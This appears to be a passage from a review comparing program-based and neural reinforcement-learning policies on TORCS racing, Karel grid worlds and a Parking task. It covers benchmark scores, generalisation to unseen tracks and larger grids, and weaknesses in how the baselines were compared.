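| PROPEL started from DDPG | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID programs | 97.76 (3) | 108.06 (2) | 140.48 (12) | crash (17) | crash (23) |
| Trees | 78.47 (4) | 85.46 (1) | crash (14) | crash (17) | crash (23) |

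The wins on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 disappear, and the crash ratios there match DDPG's exactly. On Aalborg, PROPEL now crashes more often than the DDPG networks it started from, with 12 crashes for PID programs and 14 for trees against DDPG's 10. The difference of two runs for PID programs could be chance, but there is no sign that PROPEL reduces crashes. PROPEL's corrections come from DDPG, so it has the same difficulty when the starting program cannot complete a lap.

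The results on the two easier tracks hold up much better. The trees are still level with DDPG on G-Track and 4 seconds faster on E-Road, where only one of the 25 seeds crashed. PROPEL presumably had more training than DDPG in these runs, because it started from a network that was already trained. The PID programs are 11 seconds faster on E-Road and 7 seconds faster on Aalborg when they start from a neural network instead of the hand-written program. For the seeds that finish, a fast network may be a better starting point than a slow, safe controller.

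Verma and colleagues also tested two small tasks that have no crashes and for which the hand-written controller is weak. One is MountainCar with a continuous range of forces. The other is Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there. The scores are means over 25 seeds, and higher is better.

| | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 0.59 | −875.53 |
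| DDPG | 97.16 | −132.70 |
| TRPO | 93.03 | −131.54 |
| NDPS | 66.98 | −435.71 |
| VIPER | 64.86 | −394.11 |
| PROPEL with PID programs | 95.63 | −187.71 |
| PROPEL with trees | 96.56 | −139.09 |

On MountainCar, both forms of PROPEL score no more than 2 points below DDPG, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of DDPG's scores across seeds (3.21). On Pendulum, if the hand-written controller counts as 0% and DDPG as 100%, PROPEL reaches 93% with PID programs and 99% with trees, while NDPS reaches 59% and VIPER 65%. PROPEL's advantage over plain distillation doesn't come only from starting with a competent controller, because the starting controller for MountainCar scores almost nothing.

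### Neural policies with the same help

A fairer test on the hard tracks would give the network a hand-written controller too. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper that shares several authors with PROPEL, includes an experiment of this kind. Its method blends the two at every step:

action = (network's action + k × controller's action) / (1 + k)

With k at 4, the controller supplies four fifths of each action and the network one fifth. This reduces the policy variance caused by noisy gradients to 1/25 of its usual size, but a large k also keeps the car close to the controller's slow driving. An adaptive version adjusts k at each step, raising it when the network has just predicted its future reward badly and lowering it when the predictions are accurate.

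The experiment used the CG-Speedway track, a PID-like controller for each of the three actions, and five runs for each setting of k. Laps timed out after 150 seconds. The adaptive blend was faster than the controller alone and DDPG alone, and its results varied much less between runs than DDPG's. Without the controller's help, PPO and TRPO never completed a lap.

A hand-written controller can make neural training in TORCS faster and steadier, as it does for PROPEL. The way the controller is used also seems to matter. In a CartPole test from the same paper, networks that first learned to imitate a controller and then trained as usual still varied a lot between runs, and they scored lower than the permanent blend. A good starting point alone might therefore not be enough for DDPG on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2. PROPEL keeps its program in control throughout training and allows the network only a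 small correction, which has a similar steadying effect. Verma reports that PROPEL's rewards varied significantly less over 25 seeds than those of two methods without a controller, DDPG and a neural method that used target policy smoothing (a common technique for steadier training).

The blended driver is a hybrid because the controller still supplies part of every action during the race. The experiment also covers just one track, and DDPG can learn to drive that track without help. The results on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 therefore still lack a matched neural baseline. In every round, PROPEL trains a program with a neural correction that could serve as one, but the published lap times are only for the programs that imitate this combination.

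## Karel grid worlds: programs with loops against PPO

Programs in the Karel grid world can contain loops, so a few lines of code can repeat a manoeuvre for as long as the task requires. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) searched for such programs on six small tasks and compared them with two kinds of network trained by PPO. The programs did better on some tasks, but on another a network scored twice as high. Later search methods raised the programs' scores to the maximum on all six tasks, but the neural scores available for comparison still date from 2021.

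### The robot, its tasks and one program

Karel is a language for teaching beginners to program a robot on a grid. The robot has five actions: moving forward one cell, turning left, turning right, putting down a marker and picking one up. It also has five true-or-false perceptions. Three are whether the way is clear in front, to the left and to the right, and the other two are whether its own cell contains markers and whether it contains none. Those two are always opposites, so there are only 16 possible readings.

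Programs combine actions and perceptions using if, if-else, while and repeat (a fixed number of times). They cannot define variables, so a program's only memory is its current position in the code.

| Task | Grid | Goal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 12 × 12 | Reach a marker on a staircase | 1 for reaching it, −1 for leaving the stairs |
| FourCorner | 12 × 12 | Put a marker in each corner | Share of corners marked, or 0 after any misplaced marker |
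| TopOff | 12 × 12 | Add a marker to each marked cell of the bottom row | Progress along the row before the first mistake, plus a bonus for ending in the last cell |
| Maze | 8 × 8 | Find a marker in a random maze | 1 for finding it |
| CleanHouse | 14 × 22 | Pick up ten markers in an apartment | Share picked up |
| Harvester | 8 × 8 | Pick up a marker from every cell | Share picked up |

A perfect run scores 1 on every task. Grid sizes include the surrounding wall, so Harvester has 36 open cells. A robot that collects 18 of its 36 markers scores 0.5.

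The following program for FourCorner came from LEAPS, the search method of Trivedi and colleagues, in a run that allowed programs of up to 100 tokens (words of code). It is shortened here and written in the style of Python:

```
turn_right()                        # many times over
while front_is_clear(): move()
turn_right()
while front_is_clear(): move()      # the program repeats
turn_right()                        # these three lines for
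put_marker()                        # the other corners
```

Suppose the robot is on the bottom row after the opening turns, facing left, three cells from the corner. The first loop moves it to the wall, and it turns right to face up. The second loop moves it nine cells up to the top left corner, where it turns right again and puts down a marker. The repeated lines then take it along the top, down the right side and back along the bottom, and it marks the corner at the end of each side. The opening turns are mostly unnecessary. The program doesn't depend on the width of the grid, because each loop ends at a wall instead of after a set number of moves.

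### How LEAPS searches

LEAPS (learning embeddings for latent program synthesis) tries to avoid sudden jumps in behaviour by mapping programs to points in a continuous space, where neighbouring points should represent programs that behave alike.

It builds this space before it is given any task. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and trained an autoencoder on 35,000 of them. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder. Here the encoder compresses a program's text into a list of 256 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the text from that list.

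Training only to rebuild the text would group programs by wording. "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" do the same thing, so the training also has two targets for behaviour. One rewards the decoder when the rebuilt program takes the same actions as the original. If the programs match for the first 6 of 10 actions and then differ, the reward is 0.6, even if some later actions match. The other trains an extra network to predict the program's actions from the 256 numbers.

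For each task, LEAPS then searches the space with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of points (16 to 64, depending on the task) around a centre.
2. Decode each point into a program and run it from ten random starts.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the points with the highest returns.
4. Repeat until the search achieves the maximum return for ten rounds in a row, or until 1,000 rounds have passed.

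The search has no neural teacher and no sketch for each task, but people still influence which programs it is likely to find. Carvalho and colleagues list probabilities for the random programs that make half of all actions "move" and half of all conditions a test of whether the way ahead is clear, which suits tasks about walking around rooms. The main experiments also limit programs to 45 tokens, which favours loops over long lists of actions.

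### Returns on the small grids

One neural baseline is a convolutional network that takes the whole grid as input. The other is an LSTM, a network with a memory, which receives only the five perceptions available to the program. VIPER's trees, which cannot contain loops, imitate the best PPO network. The table gives mean returns over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | PPO, convolutional | PPO, LSTM | VIPER | LEAPS | Gap, convolutional | Gap, LSTM |
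|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.13 (0.29) | 0.02 (0.02) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.00 | −0.87 |
| FourCorner | 0.29 (0.05) | 0.36 (0.44) | 0.40 (0.42) | 0.45 (0.40) | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| TopOff | 0.32 (0.07) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.30 (0.06) | 0.81 (0.07) | −0.49 | −0.18 |
| Maze | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.69 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.18 (0.14) | −0.18 | −0.17 |
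| Harvester | 0.90 (0.10) | 0.32 (0.18) | 0.51 (0.07) | 0.45 (0.28) | +0.45 | −0.13 |

LEAPS beats the convolutional network on FourCorner, TopOff and CleanHouse, ties with it on StairClimber and Maze, and clearly loses to it on Harvester. LEAPS also beats the LSTM on every task except Maze, where all three methods score 1.00.

The choice of network matters as much as the choice between network and program. On StairClimber, PPO scores 1.00 with the convolutional network, which sees the whole grid, and 0.13 with the LSTM, but the LSTM does better on TopOff. A third network, built only from convolutional layers, scores 0.46 on Harvester, about the same as LEAPS and half the score of the ordinary convolutional network. If we use the better of PPO's two main networks on each task, PPO and LEAPS both average 0.65 over the six tasks. Choosing the network after seeing the results slightly favours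 PPO, but the programs' overall lead clearly depends on which network PPO uses.

Some of the individual wins are also uncertain. On FourCorner, LEAPS leads the LSTM by 0.09, about a third of the standard error of that difference, so five seeds are too few to tell which is better. Its lead over the convolutional network on TopOff is much more certain, at 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.07 for each method.

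Scores for LEAPS have also varied between papers. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) reran it in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, using a scale with a maximum of 1.1. LEAPS scored 0.74 on StairClimber, with a standard deviation of 0.49, compared with a perfect 1.00 in 2021.

### Why neither side reached the maximum

Karel is unusual because the best possible program score is known to be 1. Trivedi and colleagues solved each task with a hand-written program in the same language, so any program return below 1 means the search missed a better program. On Harvester, LEAPS falls 0.55 short of the maximum and the convolutional network falls 0.10 short, a gap of 0.45. The network's higher return is therefore not evidence that programs are unsuited to the task. LEAPS's best program for Harvester was a plain list of actions, while the hand-written solution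 uses loops and is more complex than most of the random programs that shaped the search space.

Small edits could recover much of the loss. Three people who could program but did not know Karel edited LEAPS's median programs. With at most five changes, they raised the average on Harvester from 0.47 to 0.89 and on FourCorner from 0.25 to 0.92.

The networks' failure on FourCorner is also mainly a training failure. A rule with no loops or memory can solve the task, although Trivedi and colleagues attribute LEAPS's advantage there to loops. Under this rule, the robot moves whenever the way ahead is clear. When it is blocked, it puts down a marker if it is in an unmarked corner, and otherwise it turns right. The five perceptions are enough to recognise a corner, so either network or a VIPER tree could represent this rule. PPO probably has trouble finding it because a single misplaced marker reduces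 the return to 0. An untrained network puts down markers almost at random, so nearly all of its early episodes return 0.

Trivedi and colleagues tuned PPO seriously, trying 72 combinations of settings for each network and task and keeping the one with the best average over five seeds. However, they fixed the learning rate and gave each run only 2 million environment steps. A LEAPS search that runs to its limit on FourCorner tests 64,000 programs from ten starts each, which takes 640,000 episodes. Even at ten steps per episode, that would be 6.4 million steps, about three times as many as each PPO run had.

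LEAPS also has a head start from training on random programs. To test whether this would help a network, Trivedi and colleagues trained a decoder on action sequences from the same programs, then trained a network to choose among the decoded sequences. With the full grid as input, this method scored below ordinary PPO on five of the six tasks. But each choice commits the robot to a fixed sequence, so the robot cannot react to a wall or a marker partway through, as it could when running a program. Other ways of giving a network the same head start might still help.

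### Better searches in the same language

*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) addressed LEAPS's difficulty with long programs. Its method, HPRL, uses PPO to train a network that takes the whole grid as input and selects a point in the program space. The robot runs the program decoded from that point, and the network then selects another point based on the new state of the grid. HPRL scored 1.00 on all six tasks, but it is a hybrid, because a neural network chooses each program.

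The same paper retrained LEAPS on a larger, more varied set of a million random programs. This raised LEAPS's score on Harvester from 0.45 to 0.82, which removes most of the convolutional network's lead there.

HPRL also introduced four harder tasks. In DoorKey, picking up a marker in one room earns 0.5 and opens the door to a second room, where reaching the goal earns another 0.5. In OneStroke, the robot must visit every cell without crossing its own path. In Seeder, it must put one marker in each cell, and in Snake, it collects markers while dragging a body that grows with each one.

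Carvalho and colleagues then dropped the learned space and used hill climbing on the code itself, testing up to 250 variants per step and restarting from a new random program whenever the search got stuck. With up to a million program evaluations per run and 32 seeds, hill climbing scored 1.00 on all six original tasks. A different search in the learned space also scored 1.00 on all six with the same budget, so much of the improvement over LEAPS on these tasks came from a better or longer search. Searching the code directly had a clearer advantage on the harder tasks, scoring 0.84 against 0.50 on DoorKey and 0.65 against 0.26 on Snake.

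These budgets are far larger than PPO's. Each evaluation ran a program from 16 starts, so a full search could use 16 million episodes, or eight episodes for every step PPO took in 2021.

Two later methods use language models to shorten the search. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, gave GPT-4 a description of the map, the starting position and the goal. GPT-4 wrote Python programs, which their system, LLM-GS, converted to Karel code and improved by hill climbing. The best of GPT-4's programs scored 1.00 on StairClimber, FourCorner and TopOff before any search. On DoorKey, LLM-GS converged within about 500,000 evaluations, while the earlier methods had not converged after a million. LLM-GS benefits from the task description as well as from GPT-4's ability to write code, whereas PPO has to discover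 the goal from reward alone.

*InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) searched for policies using parts of programs written by a language model. GPT-4o wrote 100 programs, and InnateCoder split each into all its sub-programs. For example, "if the way is clear, move and turn left" yields the whole statement, "move", "turn left", and "move and turn left". InnateCoder removed parts that duplicated another's behavior and used the rest as options, which are routines that a policy can call. During hill climbing, it inserted an option about 60% of the time and random code otherwise.

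The InnateCoder experiments used a stricter version of Karel, in which bumping into a wall ends the episode with a negative reward. This rule can greatly lower the returns of programs like the one LEAPS found for Maze, which repeatedly turns right and tries to move without checking for a wall. LEAPS's search method scored 1.00 on Maze in 2021 but only 0.09 under the new rule with a budget of 100,000 episodes. The rule may also help to explain why GPT-4o's complete programs performed poorly in these experiments, although GPT-4's had solved several tasks in the LLM-GS experiments.

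The table compares the methods on the two hardest original tasks and the four newer ones. The last two rows use the stricter rule.

| | CleanHouse | Harvester | DoorKey | OneStroke | Seeder | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| HPRL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Hill climbing, up to 1 million programs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
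| GPT-4's best program, before search | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Hill climbing, 100,000 episodes | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| InnateCoder, 100,000 episodes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

InnateCoder does better than plain hill climbing on the same budget, especially on CleanHouse. Its scores of 0.49 on DoorKey and 0.39 on Snake are lower than those of the much longer hill-climbing search, but they aren't directly comparable because the rules differ.

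### A widening gap with a fixed neural baseline

Subtracting each program score from the better of the two 2021 networks makes it look as if programs have pulled far ahead:

| Better network minus program | FourCorner | TopOff | CleanHouse | Harvester | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS (2021) | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.17 | +0.45 | 0.00 |
| Hill climbing (2024) | −0.64 | −0.37 | −0.99 | −0.10 | −0.35 |

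The neural scores are the same in both rows, so the entire change comes from the programs' scores. The HPRL paper describes its baselines as reproduced with the 2021 code. But for the two PPO networks, VIPER, and LEAPS, all 24 means and 24 standard deviations match the 2021 figures to the second decimal place. With standard deviations as large as 0.44 over five seeds, new runs would almost certainly have given different numbers, so the figures were probably carried over.

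Carvalho and colleagues did not train a plain neural policy and cited the 2021 results as evidence that the tasks are hard for neural networks. The LLM-GS experiments compare only methods that search for programs. The InnateCoder paper's deep reinforcement learning baseline for Karel is HPRL, which itself runs programs. Rajabpour and colleagues did retrain PPO in 2025, giving it its last action as an extra input, for tests that included larger grids.

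The later results are good evidence that program search has improved, and they confirm that LEAPS's low scores came from its search. They do not show that PPO would still score 0.36 on FourCorner or 0.01 on CleanHouse with millions of episodes, new tuning or a description of the goal. The best programs now score the maximum on the six original tasks, so a retrained network could at most match them there. Either approach could lead on the four harder tasks, since the best hill-climbing result on Snake, for example, is 0.65, but none of these papers gives a plain neural policy's score on any of them.

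## Unseen tracks and larger grids: the programs' advantage and what happened when it was re-tested

A Karel program whose loops end at a wall should work as well in a large room as in a small one. Researchers check such expectations with out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, which run a finished policy on a track, grid or setting that was not in its training. Programs had some of their clearest early wins in these tests, several of which the network failed completely. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues repeated three of the comparisons in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a 2026 paper that grew out of their 2025 preprint. With a different reward in TORCS and fewer observations in Karel, networks passed most of the tests that earlier networks had failed. In TORCS, though, they had to drive more slowly than the program to pass.

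### Crashes on unseen tracks

In 2018, Verma and colleagues tested the NDPS program and its neural teacher from each of two training tracks on two other tracks of comparable difficulty. The program finished on all four unseen tracks, while the network crashed on all of them.

| Training track | Unseen track | Program: average lap (s) | Program: average speed | Network: distance before crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
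| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | 100.57 | 114 km/h | 1,608 m (50% of a lap) |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | 111.59 | 105 km/h | 1,902 m (58%) |
| Aalborg | Alpine-2 | 196.68 | 69 km/h | 1,688 m (45%) |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 199.77 | 59 km/h | 3,232 m (99%) |

The speeds and percentages use the track lengths from the 2019 experiment. The network's four failures varied in severity. On Ruudskogen it crashed about 40 metres before the end of its first lap, while on the other tracks it got roughly halfway round.

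Each program's average speed changes little from track to track. The CG-Speedway-1 program averages 120 km/h on its own track and 114 and 105 km/h on the new ones. The Aalborg program averages 59 km/h on its own track and 69 and 59 km/h on the new ones. The speeds stay similar because each program aims for a fixed engine speed, so the car does not speed up on straights and never reaches a bend much faster than it did in training.

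Verma and colleagues ran a larger test with PROPEL in 2019, racing drivers trained on each of five tracks on the other four. Each entry below gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 seeds, first for PROPEL's PID programs and then for DDPG. "Crash" means the driver crashed in more than half of the seeds.

| Training track | On G-Track | On E-Road | On Aalborg | On Ruudskogen | On Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
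| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
| Alpine-2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

Most of the programs finished in 10 of the 20 pairings, while most of the networks finished in only 2. The networks were faster in those 2. The networks trained on Aalborg lapped G-Track in less than half the programs' time, presumably because a network that reads the distance sensors can speed up when the road opens out.

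The 10 to 2 count overstates the programs' advantage in transfer. On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, 17 and 23 of the 25 DDPG networks had already crashed on the training track. Networks that never learned to drive can't show how well driving transfers, so the eight crashes in those two rows belong with the training results. Among the other 12 pairings, the programs lead by 5 to 2. Even there, the Aalborg row favours the programs because ten of its networks failed in training. If those ten also crashed on the other tracks, three more failures were enough to make the median result a crash.

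The programs also did worse on unseen tracks than in 2018. The published NDPS program trained on Aalborg finished Alpine-2, but most of the PROPEL programs trained on Aalborg crashed there. Programs trained on easier tracks usually failed to finish Alpine-2 as well.

### A more cautious reward in TORCS

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the networks crashed because they had learned to drive too fast. On a track that never forces a driver to slow down, flat-out driving earns the highest return, and the driver gets no practice at braking for sharp bends. To test this idea, they put a weight β on the reward for speed along the road:

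reward = β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V |TrackPos|

The weight β was lowered from 1.0 in the original reward to 0.5. Because every term contains the speed V, a car that stays straight and central still earns more reward by going faster. The lower weight increases the penalty for drifting off the centre line relative to the reward for speed.

For example, suppose one car drives at 100 km/h, 30% of the way from the centre line to the edge, while another drives at 60 km/h, 10% of the way. Both point straight ahead. With β at 1.0, the fast car gets a reward of 70 per step and the slow one 54. With β at 0.5, the fast car gets 20 and the slow one 24, so careful driving now gets the higher reward.

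Rajabpour and colleagues then tested the networks that had learned to complete laps with this reward on unseen tracks. These were 13 of the 30 networks trained on G Track 1 (called CG-Speedway-1 in 2018) and 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg. They report that 76% of the 13 finished on G Track 2 and 69% on E-Road, which corresponds to 10 and 9 networks. All four from Aalborg finished on both of their unseen tracks. The percentages below are shares of all the networks trained, including those that never learned to complete laps on their training track.

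| Training track | Networks | Learned the training track | Finished first unseen track | Finished second unseen track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G Track 1 | 30 | 13 (43%) | G Track 2: 10 (33%) | E-Road: 9 (30%) |
| Aalborg | 15 | 4 (27%) | Alpine-2: 4 (27%) | Ruudskogen: 4 (27%) |

The higher rates are relevant to someone who can test each network on the training track and discard the failures, since most of the networks that pass will transfer. For someone measuring the total training needed, the failures count too, and about one network in three succeeds. NDPS transferred in all three of its seeds, but that is a small sample, and an NDPS program also needs a neural teacher that has learned the track.

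The comparison with the original reward rests on only three networks, all of which crashed, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If those networks had transferred as often as the cautious ones from G Track 1, the probability of all three failing would be about 1% on G Track 2 and 3% on E-Road. So storing the policy in a network did not make the 2018 crashes unavoidable.

However, the cautious network takes 1:17 to lap G Track 1, compared with about 1:01 for the program and 54 seconds for the 2018 network. The program still has an advantage, because it transfers and is faster than the cautious network. A weight between 0.5 and 1.0 might produce a network that matches the program in both speed and transfer, but the results at 0.5 and 1.0 don't show whether it would.

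Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs transfer because the searches fail to find the fastest drivers, and that better-optimised programs would crash on unseen tracks too. PROPEL's own results allow a partial check. For each training track, the table gives the speed of PROPEL's PID programs (track length divided by median lap time) and the number of unseen tracks on which most of them finished.

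| Training track | Average speed in training | Unseen tracks finished, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Alpine-2 | 53 km/h | 3 |
| Aalborg | 63 km/h | 3 |
| Ruudskogen | 95 km/h | 2 |
| E-Road | 98 km/h | 1 |
| G-Track | 122 km/h | 1 |

The slowest programs transfer best, as the conjecture predicts, but they were also trained on the most demanding tracks, so the tracks they haven't seen are mostly easier. PROPEL's regression trees are a second clue. They were faster than the PID programs on all five training tracks, and Verma and colleagues found that they transferred less well, though better than DDPG. But trees can also use many more sensors, which might itself hurt transfer. One could test the conjecture directly by raising the target engine speed in one of the published programs step by step and recording when it starts to crash on the unseen tracks.

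### Smaller observations in Karel

In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues reported a similar advantage for programs in Karel. They moved LEAPS's programs and PPO's networks from 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 grids to 100 × 100 grids. On several tasks the programs kept their scores, while the networks' scores fell to near zero.

In the re-test, Rajabpour and colleagues gave PPO a simpler network with no view of the whole grid and no internal memory. It received only the perceptions available to a program and the robot's last action. The table compares this network's mean returns over 30 seeds with the 2021 scores. The third column shows the score of the better of PPO's two main 2021 networks on each task.

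| | LEAPS, small grid | PPO in 2021, small grid | PPO with last action, small grid | PPO with last action, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The new network scores the maximum on four tasks at both grid sizes. Its inputs mean the same thing on any grid, because a wall in front of the robot looks the same whether the room is 6 cells wide or 98. A network that reads the full grid can base its choices on particular arrangements of cells, and a 100 × 100 grid contains arrangements that did not appear in training.

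The last action gives the network a very short memory, which matters when a manoeuvre takes two steps. In a maze, for instance, a robot can find the marker by keeping to the wall on its right. One way to write that rule is:

```
def policy(front_clear, right_clear, last_action):
    if right_clear and last_action != "turn_right":
        return "turn_right"
    if front_clear:
        return "move"
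    return "turn_left"
```

Suppose the robot reaches an opening on its right and turns to face it. The passage it came along is now on its right and is also clear. Unless the rule takes the last action into account, the robot will turn right again, back the way it came, instead of moving into the opening. A rule that uses the last action this way doesn't depend on the size of the maze, and a small network can easily represent it. On StairClimber, the nearby cells can look the same whether the robot is going up or down the stairs, and the last action distinguishes the two cases.

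Harvester needs a longer memory. A robot that clears the grid row by row, working upwards, must turn left at the right-hand end of a row and right at the left-hand end. At both ends it has a wall in front, clear cells on either side and the same last action, so the network cannot determine which way to turn. A program can, because its position in the code depends on whether the robot is crossing the row to the right or to the left.

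The network's scores suggest that it instead learned mainly to circle the outer wall. A robot that did only that would collect 20 of the 36 markers on the small grid, a score of 0.56, and 388 of the 9,604 on the large one, a score of 0.04. The network scored 0.59 and 0.04. The large grid's limit of 10,000 steps would hold even a perfect robot to about half the markers, since each one takes a step to reach and a step to pick up, but the network collected far fewer than that.

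On the small grids too, the large leads of the 2024 hill-climbing programs on FourCorner and TopOff disappear against the new network. It had the same 2 million environment steps as its predecessors, so much of the apparent gap came from how PPO was set up. The re-test did not include CleanHouse, where the programs' lead was largest.

It is harder to tell which change caused the improvement. The LSTM of 2021 already received the same perceptions as the program and could in principle retain its last action, yet it failed on most of the small grids. Restricting the observations was therefore not enough without a network that PPO could train easily. Rajabpour and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, which the 2021 experiments had fixed, and on three tasks they trained from every possible starting arrangement. They chose the settings using only the returns on the small grids.

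The short list of perceptions is a form of human help. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* that when a method learns which information to discard, nobody knows whether the learned filter will work on unfamiliar observations. In Karel, fixed rules in the simulator compute the perceptions, so this filtering works on any grid. Programs have had this help from the start, and the re-test gave it to a network as well.

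### Two winners in Parking

In the Parking task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars without hitting them. The parked cars are 12.0 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test, so the test requires more careful manoeuvring. Inala and colleagues designed the task in 2020 for programmatic state machines, which are programs with several driving modes and simple conditions for switching between them. Such a program can alternate between forward and reverse as many times as the gap requires.

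Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 deep Q-networks (DQNs). They chose DQN because it did better than PPO and DDPG in early trials. Each policy then attempted 100 starting positions from the training range and 100 from the test range.

| | State machines | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success rate, test gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training starts | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
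| Policies that solved all 100 test starts | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks' average success in the test is two percentage points higher than the state machines', but the state machines include more perfect policies. Neither lead is convincing. If two perfect policies were placed at random among the 45, both would be state machines 44% of the time. The difference in average success is also small compared with the variation among the state machines, two of which solve every start while the other 28 solve about 10% of the test starts on average.

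Rajabpour and colleagues also compare how far scores fall from training to test: 10 percentage points for the state machines and 68 for DQN. This comparison can make a weak policy look good, because a policy that seldom succeeds in training cannot fall far. A user who wants a driver for tight spaces would care more about the test scores, and would pick one of the two state machines that were perfect on the test. Those two also solved every training start, so the user could have identified them before the test. Training results were a less reliable guide for the networks, since six were perfect in training but none of those six was perfect on the narrower gaps.

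The networks also had to learn from a new reward. The original benchmark only checked whether the car had crashed or gone out of bounds, so Rajabpour and colleagues added a large bonus for reaching the exit, a large penalty for unsafe moves and a smaller per-step penalty that grows with the distance from the exit. The per-step penalty encourages the car to hurry, which may not be the best preparation for a narrower gap. The abstract of *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* lists Parking among the domains where neural policies can match or exceed programs. The 2025 figures support a match in average success, but they don't show that either programs or networks transfer reliably.

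### What a policy needs in order to generalise

Rajabpour and colleagues explain their results with two conditions: the representation must allow a policy that generalises (expressivity), and the search must be able to find it (discoverability). These conditions resemble the split between a representation gap and a search gap, applied to tasks outside training.

In their view, the programming languages in these experiments allow much the same behaviour as the networks, so programs and networks rarely differ on the first condition. The earlier networks mostly failed the second. A TORCS network can represent a slow, careful driver, but the original reward led training towards a fast one. A full-grid network in Karel may be able to represent wall-following, but PPO has to learn which of the network's many inputs matter.

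Harvester is an exception to the claim that the two kinds of policy are equally expressive. The Karel language can express a row-by-row sweep with a few loops, while a plain network that receives only nearby perceptions and its last action cannot choose the correct turn. A network with a longer memory could, so the limit is specific to that network design.

*The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) sets a stricter requirement for the benchmark, that a single policy be optimal on every training and test task. The choice of inputs can break this principle. For example, the published NDPS controllers receive no information about the road ahead, so no single target engine speed suits both training tracks. A controller with that information could use one rule for both, but training on an easy track would still do little to teach it the part of the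 rule that handles sharp bends.

### SparseMaze and breadth-first search

If the existing benchmarks suit both representations, a better test of programs would require something that networks struggle to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues proposed SparseMaze, a Karel maze with corridors two cells wide. The original Maze always has a wall to follow, but in the wider one, a robot that senses only nearby cells may need to remember where it has been. A program can do this with a stack or a queue, an ordered list of places it has yet to explore.

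The neural policy used a GRU, a recurrent network that carries memory from one step to the next, and trained with PPO for 5 million steps on 20 × 20 mazes. The program came from FunSearch, a method in which a language model, here Qwen 2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. After 21 rounds, this produced a program that uses breadth-first search.

| | 20 × 20 | 100 × 100 | Runs |
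|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| PPO with a GRU | 0.09 | 0.11 | 30 |

Breadth-first search examines every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. A queue holds the cells waiting to be examined. The next cell in the queue may be on the other side of the maze, and a robot in a corridor can't jump there. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm has to make such jumps between distant cells.

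The FunSearch program gets a perfect score because it searches a map of the maze. It reads the positions of every wall, the robot and the goal from the simulator, works out the whole route and converts it into moves. The network has only local perceptions and has to explore. Because the two have different information about the maze, the program's score is little evidence about whether code is a better way to store a policy that has to explore.

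The language model also had useful information before the search began. Its prompt described the maze and explained how to read the walls and the goal's location. Its training data included code, and almost certainly contained many examples of breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm. PPO had to learn from a reward that arrives only when the robot reaches the goal.

One run is too few to measure how reliable FunSearch is, since a method that works only half the time has an even chance of succeeding on its first attempt. But the program it found uses breadth-first search, which will find a route through any maze that has one, regardless of how many runs FunSearch needed to produce the program.

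The PPO network failed to learn the task on the small mazes and scored about the same on the large ones. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about generalisation than the table might suggest.

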